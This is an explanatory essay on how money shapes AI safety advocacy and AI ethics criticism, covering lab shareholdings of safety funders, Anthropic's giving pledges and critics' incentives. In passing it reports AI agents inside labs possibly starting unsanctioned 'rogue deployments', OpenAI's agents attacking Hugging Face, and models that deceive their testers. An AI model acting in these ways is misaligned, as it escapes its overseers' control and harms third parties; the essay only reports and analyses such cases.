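Policy groups need continued access to officials. An adviser who proposes that companies publish their safety plans will get more meetings than one who proposes closing the companies, whatever either believes privately. The groups' leaders may also have commercial ties. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-founded a company that sells AI security testing while the center's advocacy arm was sponsoring SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that was later vetoed. After critics said the bill could bring the company business, he gave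 up his shares.

Evaluators are under the most pressure to sound cautious, because both labs and officials can stop talking to them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that AI agents inside the labs could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them hard to shut down. PauseAI would have good reason to quote the first half of that conclusion, and a lab would have good reason to quote the second. The first half deserves more weight coming from METR than it would from PauseAI, because METR risked its access to labs and officials by publishing it.

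## Funders of AI safety who own shares in AI companies

Some of the biggest donors to AI safety have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who made his first fortune at Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz also invested, as did a Swiss foundation that now makes safety grants under the name Macroscopic Ventures. Their shares have since risen greatly in value. These donors therefore have more money to give away when Anthropic does well, including to charities that want to stop its work.

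| Funder | Main source of money | Yearly sums, all causes | Interest in a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz's Facebook fortune | Over $1 billion in 2025, about $2 billion expected in 2026 | Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, now in a nonprofit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn | $20 million to $40 million planned for 2026 | Tallinn's early investment in Anthropic |
| Future of Life Institute | Probably a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin | Spent $46.2 million in 2025 | None known through Buterin |
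| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI shares | At least $1 billion planned for 2026 | About 26% of OpenAI |

Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives Coefficient's 2025 total, and Smith's interview with him, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), gives its 2026 figure. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the plans of Tallinn's fund. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports the OpenAI Foundation's plans.

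### Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away his Facebook fortune through the foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, finds projects for Good Ventures to fund and increasingly advises other donors too. About half of its 2026 money is for global health charities, and the rest is split among AI, animal welfare and other causes. Its AI safety grants include one of $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might work against their developers.

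In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling them. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz had been a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board and that his spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic who posts on X, claims that Good Ventures' own foundation holds the shares, and that their value rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. If he is right and used the price from Anthropic's spring funding round, the shares were worth about $11 billion at the flotation. That would pay for more than five years of Coefficient's giving at its current rate. The causes Moskovitz supports therefore probably gain from Anthropic's success, though he may no longer gain personally.

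Open Philanthropy and Anthropic also have family ties. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, the funder disclosed that he was engaged to Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher.

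Karnofsky also co-founded GiveWell, which recommends global health charities and receives a great deal of money from Coefficient. According to GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures*, Daniela Amodei has served on its board, and two members of the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors lead organisations that GiveWell's board may have to discuss. Amodei recuses herself from decisions about those organisations.

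Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many team members have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from the funder's grants, and aims to deal with such conflicts openly and fairly. But the policy applies to team members, and the donors whose money they help to spend would have the largest financial conflict.

### Tallinn, Buterin and the OpenAI Foundation

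Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which limits his influence over individual grants. A panel of recommenders estimates how useful various sums would be to each applicant, and software combines the estimates into a proposed list of grants. This process offers some protection against a conflict of interest, although Tallinn still supplies most of the money. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause, after he had invested in a lab that a pause could have hurt.

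In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent it to him unasked. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million, enough to cover 14 years of spending at its 2025 level. Buterin has no known stake in a frontier lab, so the institute can call for a ban on superintelligence without worrying about his shares. The drawback of such a large gift is that donors can't cut off the institute's funding if it does poor work.

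The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict, because it controls the company whose shares it owns. AI Coachella Valley (2026) puts the foundation's stake at roughly $220 billion. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would reduce that stake by $22 billion, equal to 22 years of grants at the rate of $1 billion a year. That rate is less than 0.5% of the stake. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be $11 billion for a stake this size.

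Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the company's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. That rule covers decisions about OpenAI's models, so it would not prevent the foundation from preferring grantees who don't challenge the company. One of the foundation's main areas is "AI resilience", or helping society withstand AI's effects, which is useful work but doesn't require OpenAI to slow down.

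### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares. At the offer price, each stake was worth about $20 billion, so the pledges were worth about $112 billion in total. The shares fell from $97.17 at the first day's close to $87.64 two trading days later, which cut the value of the pledges by nearly $13 billion, more than six times what Coefficient expects to give away this year.

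Nobody can force Anthropic's founders to honor their pledges. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) quotes the company's S-1, which calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients, and they have to keep most of their shares for some months, possibly a year.

Anthropic's founders would lose little power over the company by giving their shares away, because their majority of the votes comes from a separate special share. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that each founder keeps a say in how that share is voted as long as they retain 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the flotation. A founder could therefore give away 98% and still help to cast the controlling vote. According to Lichtenberg, Dario Amodei also votes 4.6 million shares that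 he no longer owns because he has already put them in funds for charity. Those shares were worth about $380 million at the offer price.

### Matching and donor-advised funds

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a share-donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, to which the company would add $53 billion.

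Suppose a long-serving engineer has $5 million in Anthropic shares and pledges half of them to charity. Her charities can expect $2.5 million from her and $7.5 million from Anthropic. The pledge halves her own stake in the company, but it gives her favourite causes a stake four times as large as the one she gave up. If the share price then halves, she loses $1.25 million and her charities lose $5 million.

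Many of the gifts will probably pass through donor-advised funds. An employee gives shares to a charity that runs such a fund, can usually claim a tax deduction at once, and later recommends where the money should go. She can't take the money back, but the law sets no minimum annual payout, so she can wait as long as she likes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 anyway.

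Donor-advised funds can't support election candidates, and they mostly give to ordinary charities, which may do only limited lobbying. Their money can easily go to a laboratory that studies deceptive models, but not to a group that wants to change election results. Donations from these funds are therefore more likely to support research than politics, even when the donor has no preference.

Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half. A 50% rise in the share price could more than double the fund's value.

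### Does giving the money away remove the conflict?

The less a donor plans to keep, the weaker their selfish reason to protect a lab. If the share price halved, a founder with $20 billion in shares who intended to keep it all would lose $10 billion, while one who had promised away 80% would personally lose only $2 billion.

But the charities would lose the other $8 billion, and a generous founder might mind that more. If malaria nets save a life for $5,000, $8 billion could save 1.6 million people. Someone who would never distort the truth slightly to buy a yacht might be tempted to do it to save that many lives, and would find it easier to feel good about, which makes motivated reasoning more likely.

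A founder who takes extinction seriously should want a pause that halves the share price if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.02 percentage points, even counting only people alive today. At $5,000 a life, the $8 billion lost would have bought enough nets to save 1.6 million people, or 0.02% of the 8 billion now alive. Charities would run out of the cheapest opportunities before spending that much, so the true threshold is lower.

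These donors' actions are also hard to reconcile with a simple wish to protect Anthropic. Transformer notes that Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the concern can't have started with the shares. The same donors paid for much of the research and campaigning that legislators now cite against the labs. On the day Anthropic went public, Moskovitz said that it and every other frontier lab "should slow down and stop racing". He had already given his shares away, but the statement still went against the interest of whichever nonprofit holds them.

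His $10 million gift to MIRI, which wants to halt work on superintelligence, is better evidence because it cost money. Together with other new support, it roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. In March, Transformer wrote that MIRI was unlikely to receive much from the sale of Anthropic's stock. That prediction may still hold for Anthropic's employees, whose money has mostly not arrived.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient might instead think that protests are a poor use of money. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know how Coefficient treats equally promising proposals that would help or hurt Anthropic, but funders seldom publish the proposals they reject.

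After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and the evaluator METR to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW. One of Redwood's biggest funders relies on money from a couple who had invested in OpenAI's main competitor. If that investment affected the investigation at all, it would have made Redwood harsher towards OpenAI, which is not the bias critics usually have in mind.

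### The dispute among effective altruists

Many of Anthropic's early employees were effective altruists, and the company's stock market listing has divided the movement. More than 100 people, including former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the first day of trading. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it wants to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be careful, and that it remains true to its original vision.

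The argument about money gets less attention but probably matters more for the nonprofits. Some effective altruists fear that Anthropic's donors will fund technical research that assumes superintelligence can be made safe within a few years, and neglect people who think nobody should build it. They say research charities already have plenty of money while political advocacy is badly underfunded. Others agree about the imbalance but still think the research is worth doing, and suggest that donors with no connection to Anthropic give to advocacy instead.

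*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the movement's forum, argues that Anthropic's employees read the same things, know the same people, use the same advisers and own the same stock, so their separate choices will tend to favour the same charities without anyone directing them. The essay also raises a good objection, that employees of drug companies often give to critics of the industry and some Anthropic staff may do the same. It answers that partial agreement among the donors would be enough to skew the field's direction.

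Donors who received their shares as Anthropic employees will probably agree on much of what to fund. Karnofsky has argued for measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. A donor who believes in that approach will fund evaluations and alignment research ahead of a campaign to shut down her employer, whatever her shares are worth. The bias would be real, but much of it would come from selection, because most people who thought the work indefensible would not have been at Anthropic to receive shares.

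Anthropic's staff have spent little on politics so far. Transformer counted $401,250 in donations from them to four candidates who favour regulation, compared with the $23 billion pledged to charity. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the law caps what one person may give a candidate and most of the pledged shares are still locked up. Donations to super PACs are not capped, so a few rich employees could quickly make the political total much larger.

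Karnofsky has also pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Under Anthropic's safety policy, such reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. METR told Transformer that it turns down money from AI company executives and from people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it is generally stricter than this in practice. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from lab employees. METR can refuse gifts more easily than a new group with six months of funding left, because it has more money than it can find staff to spend it on.

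*Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, another forum post, describes the risk that every group will pitch Anthropic's staff directly and that some will do so dishonestly. Each charity gains by asking, even if all the requests together exhaust the donors. A charity preparing a pitch also has a reason to postpone a harsh report about Anthropic, even before it receives any money.

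TNW also warns that if lab shares fund scrutiny of the labs, a crash would cut the budget for scrutiny when the need for it was rising. Whether the need would rise depends on why the shares crashed. If models had stopped improving, there would be less to investigate. If a model had caused a disaster, there would be more to investigate and less money for it.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed in 2022. Promised grants disappeared, and some charities had to return money they had received. Anthropic has real products and revenue, so charities are much less likely to have to return donations from its shareholders, but a charity that relies on a revocable pledge to hire staff still takes a risk.

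### The charge that a few donors shape policy

Critics outside the movement worry less about which charities get the money than about how much political influence a few rich people can buy in Washington. Much of their criticism concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which recruits people with technical expertise and pays them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was a major funder of Horizon, and that fellows were working in offices dealing with AI legislation. Critics told the newspaper that the network was steering legislators towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as bias, and that the licensing rules it favoured would help the leading labs.

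Horizon replied that it does not promote particular policies, and Open Philanthropy denied directing the fellows. Congress has also long used outside money to pay for expertise. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a similar programme since 1973, although many scientific societies share the cost of its fellows.

These replies are a better defense against the charge of giving orders than against the charge of influence. A fellowship in AI policy will attract people who already think AI is very important, and an office with one technical adviser may rely on her heavily. The effect is hard to measure because an office that asks for an AI fellow is already interested in AI, and would probably propose more AI bills than other offices even without one.

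Bass makes a much broader accusation. He says that METR, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and other groups all depend on the same holdings of Anthropic stock. In his account, these groups spread alarm, the alarm makes Anthropic richer, and the profits fund more alarm. He concludes that METR is in effect "on Anthropic's payroll".

He is right that shared funding makes the groups' warnings less independent of one another than they look. But the loop he describes works only if alarm raises Anthropic's value, and the evidence on that is weak and mixed. METR also has several other funders. And Transformer, which Tarbell publishes and Coefficient mostly funds, ran the detailed article on how Anthropic's money might distort AI safety, which included Elmore's attack on Coefficient.

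Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He defends private funding of AI oversight, arguing that governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Coefficient conceded part of the critics' case in a 2025 post, admitting that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asking other donors to correct its blind spots. Anthropic's employees could greatly increase the number of donors, but they would be less able to correct those blind spots if they took Coefficient's advice on where to give.

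## Academic AI ethics critics: funding, attention and disciplinary standing

Safety campaigners sometimes suggest that AI ethics critics dismiss the risk of extinction because it competes with their own subject for grants, headlines and legislators' time. The critics do have such interests, but the sums are small and some of their incentives favour taking that risk seriously.

### What the critics argue

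In the critics' best-known paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote about problems with large language models rather than extinction. They argued that these models use a great deal of energy, learn from more text than anyone can check, and repeat the prejudices in it. They called such a model a stochastic parrot because it strings words together by probability, without any grasp of what they mean. They worried that readers would supply the meaning themselves and trust the result.

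Bender and Alex Hanna went further in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They regard "AI" as a marketing label for a collection of unrelated programs, many of which don't do what their sellers claim. They think predictions of doom and utopia both make the product look more impressive than it is, and encourage readers to refuse it and make fun of it.

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect AI to bring change similarly slowly, with people staying in control. They take accidents and misuse seriously but consider a takeover by superintelligence speculative, and they prefer stronger defences to restrictions on who may build models.

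Suppose a hospital buys a program that drafts letters to patients. Bender and Hanna would probably expect it to produce plausible nonsense, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it to become useful after the hospital had spent years changing its routines. If the program works well next month, that is much more awkward for Bender and Hanna than for Narayanan and Kapoor.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023 that the risk of extinction was low, but that most of the people warning about it were sincere. Gebru thinks the companies should be discussing faulty and unreliable products. Anyone who explains the critics' views by their interests therefore has to account for people who disagree about whether AI even works.

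### Where the critics' money comes from

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, also relies on foundation funding.

In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation and nine others launched Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) described their aim as reducing wealthy developers' control over AI. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first pooled awards, which include $500,000 each for DAIR, AI Now and eight other organisations. Another $3 million supports a project led by the research group Data & Society to give communities a say in how AI is used. The MacArthur Foundation separately gave AI Now $2 million for work on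 national security.

Most of this money will not pay for arguments about extinction. The first recipients include the Council on Foreign Relations, a journalism centre and a group that defends students. In September, Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for another $10 million to fund community projects in education, work and culture.

AI safety groups have much more funding. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2023 tally that put Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety research at $336 million. Recent awards to just three organisations, METR, Epoch AI and Redwood Research, total about $130 million, though some of that covers several years. Humanity AI plans to spend an average of $100 million a year on areas ranging from schools to the arts. Epoch's October 2026 grant from Coefficient Giving was larger than Humanity AI's first round, including the $10 million open call that had not yet been allocated.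 The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a fairly specialised safety programme, offers about as much as that open call for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

These totals exclude the salaries that universities pay many ethics researchers and that the labs pay many safety researchers. Including them would probably widen the gap, because the labs pay well.

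A critic who depends on these foundations has a financial reason to keep talking about present harms. Ford's stated mission includes reducing poverty and injustice, and MacArthur wants the public to understand that "Silicon Valley’s vision for AI is not inevitable". An institute director who told them that superintelligence was coming and mattered more than anything else would be asking them to fund a different project.

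A famous critic who changed her mind could turn to safety funders, who have more money than her current funders and would presumably be delighted to support her. If the critics were just following the money, more of them would have moved to the safety side by now. They probably stay because of their colleagues, their reputations and their beliefs.

DAIR's small budget may affect its views, since an institute that can't afford to train a frontier model gains standing if small, specialised models turn out to be better science. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview with Satyanarayana (2026), Gebru praised Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organisation that builds language tools on its own small cluster of computers, and said that "constraints breed innovation". She finds it dull to ask what a company could do with all the data and chips in the world. She may well be right that small models are better science,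 and her preference seems to be older than the institute, since she says the puzzle of doing more with less drew her to computer science.

### Company money in AI ethics research

Technology companies also fund academic work on AI ethics. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of research on smoking. It examined AI researchers in the computer science departments of four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding could be traced had taken money from large technology companies. Nearly all of the few dozen who worked on AI ethics had some financial tie to the industry, counting internships and earlier jobs. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed that he had interned at Google.

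A total that includes internships overstates the conflicts of interest, because a summer at Google ten years ago gives a researcher much less reason to flatter the company than a grant that comes up for renewal next year.

Young, Katell and Krafft made a similar complaint in 2022 about FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They argued that it should treat company money as a conflict of interest, as medical researchers do. Some attendees seem to agree. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) reports a survey in which one participant wanted more care over giving key positions to people from big technology companies. Another said that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask" inside industry. The conference did suspend Google's sponsorship in 2021, after Google had pushed out Gebru and Mitchell.

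Company money should mostly make researchers gentler about the company's products. It might lead to more papers that treat bias as a technical fault with a technical cure, and fewer on whether anyone should sell the product. It gives researchers little reason to take a particular view of extinction, since the companies disagree about it. The critics who attack talk of extinction most fiercely also tend to refuse company money, so this money is a poor explanation for what they say about it.

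### Press, hearings and books

In his *Undark* essay, Calo argued that "money and attention are finite", so time spent on speculative risks leaves less for concrete ones. He thought worrying about extinction would cost companies little, because the response would be white papers, workshops and donations to computer science departments. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but it fits less well now that some proposals would let a government block a model's training.

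If attention is finite, a critic has a personal stake in where it goes, because reporters writing about extinction call other people. But reporters also like to quote someone who disagrees. On 30 September 2026 Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize whose organisers chose from 200 nominations. ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) quotes a citation about concentrated power and justice, with no mention of extinction. She would have won the prize without the extinction debate, but when Democracy Now! interviewed her the next day, its headline about "the real existential risk" drew on the fear she calls overblown.

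*The AI Con* also has more to argue against, and probably more readers, because so many people say that AI will save or destroy the world. Gebru has a memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, to promote as well. The money is modest. If two authors share royalties of $3 a copy and sell 30,000 copies, they make $45,000 each. The standing they gain from the book is probably worth more to them, and having "con" in its title makes it harder for them to say later that the product was real.

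Places at official meetings are more limited than press coverage. If a committee calls only four witnesses, giving another of those places to somebody who fears human extinction leaves one fewer for everybody else. AlgorithmWatch reports that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich became one of four senators who ran the Senate's AI forums in 2023. Critics can reasonably worry about who chooses the participants. Still, the first forum included Deborah Raji, a well-known researcher on biased algorithms, alongside the chief executives.

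### What linguistics, sociology and law reward

Academics earn standing by giving the kinds of explanation their field values. Linguists earn it by showing how much speakers rely on meaning and shared context, and Bender argues against language models on those grounds. If a program trained only on text turned out to understand it, linguists would lose some of their authority on what counts as understanding.

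Sociologists such as Hanna gain professional standing by tracing problems to institutions, labour and power. Lawyers ask who is responsible and which existing rule that person broke. Both dislike the claim that "the AI did it" because it draws attention away from the people who built, bought and profited from the system.

Who counts as an expert also depends on how the threat is defined. If the main danger is hiring software that rejects black applicants, an official needs advice from people who know employment law and the history of discrimination. A computer scientist can help, but can't say what a fair outcome would be. If the danger is instead a model that deceives its testers, the official needs someone who can analyze how the model works, and a sociologist becomes an outside commentator. Calo made this point when he wrote that pretending AI is an existential threat "only elevates the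 status of the people closest to AI".

Calo is a law professor, and his remark also applies to his own field. If computer scientists gain authority when people define the danger by what machines can do, law professors lose it, so both groups have a professional reason to prefer their own definition.

An academic's discipline doesn't predict their views on AI risk very well. Gebru, Narayanan and Kapoor are all computer scientists, and philosophers did much of the early work on extinction. People's existing views also influence which discipline they choose. Someone who thinks that institutions cause most problems is more likely to become a sociologist, and would probably look for institutional causes of AI's harms regardless of how that affected her standing.

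### How separate the two fields are

If researchers on each side mostly work with others on their own side, then a critic who came to fear extinction, or a safety researcher who came to doubt it, would risk disappointing most of her colleagues. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how separate the two sides are in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, by 20,690 people. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 were purely on ethics and 609 covered both.

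They then built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking co-authors. Of these links, 83.1% joined people of the same type. Safety researchers made up 27% of the network, but 73.5% of their links were with other safety researchers. For ethics researchers, the figures were 22% and 68.2%. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

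People in both fields therefore clearly prefer to work with others in their own field, but the divide is less sharp than Roytburg and Miller suggest. The best-connected 5% of people lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller stress as a sign that a small elite holds the fields together. But the figure is still 86.4% when the field labels are shuffled, so nearly all of it comes from a few prolific people dominating the network, as they would in any network of this kind. Also, 51% of the people in the network counted as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both lists.

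A bigger problem is how broadly the labels define safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reclassified 4,317 of the same papers with a narrower definition. It confirmed 85.8% of the ethics papers as being about ethics or safety, but only 36.9% of the safety papers. The rest of the safety papers were about making software reliable or about machine learning in general. Roytburg and Miller's decision to include such work is defensible, but it means that many of their safety researchers may never have thought about extinction. Part of the gap they measured is probably the ordinary one between engineers and people who study society.

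The study was also based on co-authorship, not citations. Heart surgeons and dermatologists seldom write papers together either, but that doesn't mean they dismiss each other's work. The study is decent evidence that a critic's close colleagues will mostly be other critics, but it can't show that anyone has adopted a view to please those colleagues.

Roytburg and Miller point out that AI ethics and AI safety researchers share some goals. Ethics researchers ask companies to explain how a system reached a decision, while safety researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, and the same tools could serve both. Funders and conferences that kept the fields apart would waste some of what each group has learned.

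### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The critics' most common complaint about extinction warnings is that they distract people from harms AI is already causing. In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. The complaint assumes that the total attention paid to AI is fixed, so more attention to one danger means less for another.

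Attention to extinction risk need not come at the expense of attention to present harms. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI a month, including 40 on present harms and 10 on extinction. If the editor adds 20 stories about extinction and drops 20 reviews of new gadgets, the paper still runs 40 stories on present harms. Those harms might even get more attention, if readers who are frightened by one story about AI become curious about others.

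Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

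Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table gives the difference in ratings between people who had read about extinction and people who had read nothing. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
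|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. It did not consistently make them less worried about anything else, and in February it made them more worried about immediate harms too. Only one result supports the critics, the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in a larger sample in June. A few odd results are to be expected with 69 registered hypotheses.

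People in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn’t be ‘either-or.’"

This is good evidence about readers, but critics mostly worry about institutions. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but a minister with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the same distinction. It accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, official agendas and regulators' attention unsettled. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with the coverage of 2026.

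An earlier tally on the Effective Altruism Forum did look at institutions. Its author, who worked in AI governance and felt closer to the safety side, collected evidence from the months after extinction became a mainstream topic in the spring of 2023:

- President Biden's executive order on AI, that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned about distraction, called it "quite comprehensive".
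- Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy.
- Google searches for most present harms and for most of their best-known critics held steady or rose. A simple statistical model found that interest in extinction went with slightly more interest in Bender and slightly less in copyright.
- The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. That is an increase of about 65% a year.
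- Ten foundations promised more than $200 million that November for work on AI's present effects.

The clearest case of crowding out was Britain's AI Safety Summit, where three of the four discussions about risk concerned catastrophes. The organisers said other bodies were already dealing with bias and jobs. That may have been true, but it would not have reassured anybody who worked on those issues. But the House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

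None of these observations is strong evidence on its own. Foundations decide on grants months in advance, and the executive order might have done more about bias if nobody had mentioned extinction. Everything to do with AI was also growing in 2023, so a subject could get more attention than before even as its share fell. But the critics' subject did not disappear from view, which was their worst fear, and the launch of Humanity AI two years later makes that outcome look even less likely.

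Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, argue that these messages have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, safety campaigners have a reason to talk about present harms themselves. The preprint predates the alarming incidents of 2026, which may have changed which messages work.

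This weakens the case that critics dismiss extinction risk out of self-interest. If attention isn't a fixed sum, critics lose little when other people worry about extinction, so they gain little by ridiculing that worry. Safety campaigners who accuse critics of guarding their territory assume that attention is a fixed sum, as do critics who complain of distraction.

However, people respond to the stakes they think they have. A critic who is sure that every headline about extinction displaces one about bias has a reason to resent those headlines, even if she is mistaken. The distraction argument also depends on the size of the danger, which the evidence about headlines can't settle. Attention to the risk that AI kills everyone wouldn't be a distraction if the chance were 10%, but would be a waste if it were negligible.

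### Shared opponents

Critics also have strategic reasons to take the risk of extinction more seriously than they do. They want companies to disclose more, face lawsuits and be regulated from outside instead of regulating themselves. Many safety campaigners want the same, and have more money and better access to legislators. A critic who conceded that AI might kill everyone would gain powerful allies and another argument against the labs. She could still call the products unreliable, since an unreliable product is dangerous when it controls a power grid.

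AI ethics critics have mostly turned down an alliance with AI safety researchers. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence of AI's dangers. Within days, the paper's four authors published a reply. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling AI-generated material, but accused it of fearmongering and hype, and asked for rules requiring companies to be open about their data and accountable for their products. Their reply is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's description of support for the pause as common ground between the two fields.

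Turning down an ally against a common opponent means giving up support, so it is some evidence that the disagreement is real. The refusal is consistent with both sincere doubt about superintelligence and a deep dislike of longtermism.

### Gebru's exit from Google

A researcher who criticises a technology company can lose her job. In late 2020 managers at Google told Gebru to withdraw "Stochastic Parrots" or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She set conditions for agreeing and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect.

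Gebru says Google fired her, and Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) gives the paper as the reason. On her profile page, she also cites her efforts to draw attention to discrimination at work. Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said at the time that the paper had ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. Two months later, Google fired Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files.

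Gebru lost a well-paid job over her criticism of language models two years before ChatGPT was released, when the debate about extinction had hardly begun. She can't have formed the criticism to compete with that debate for attention. The episode is weaker evidence about the motives behind her view of extinction risk, which the paper didn't discuss.

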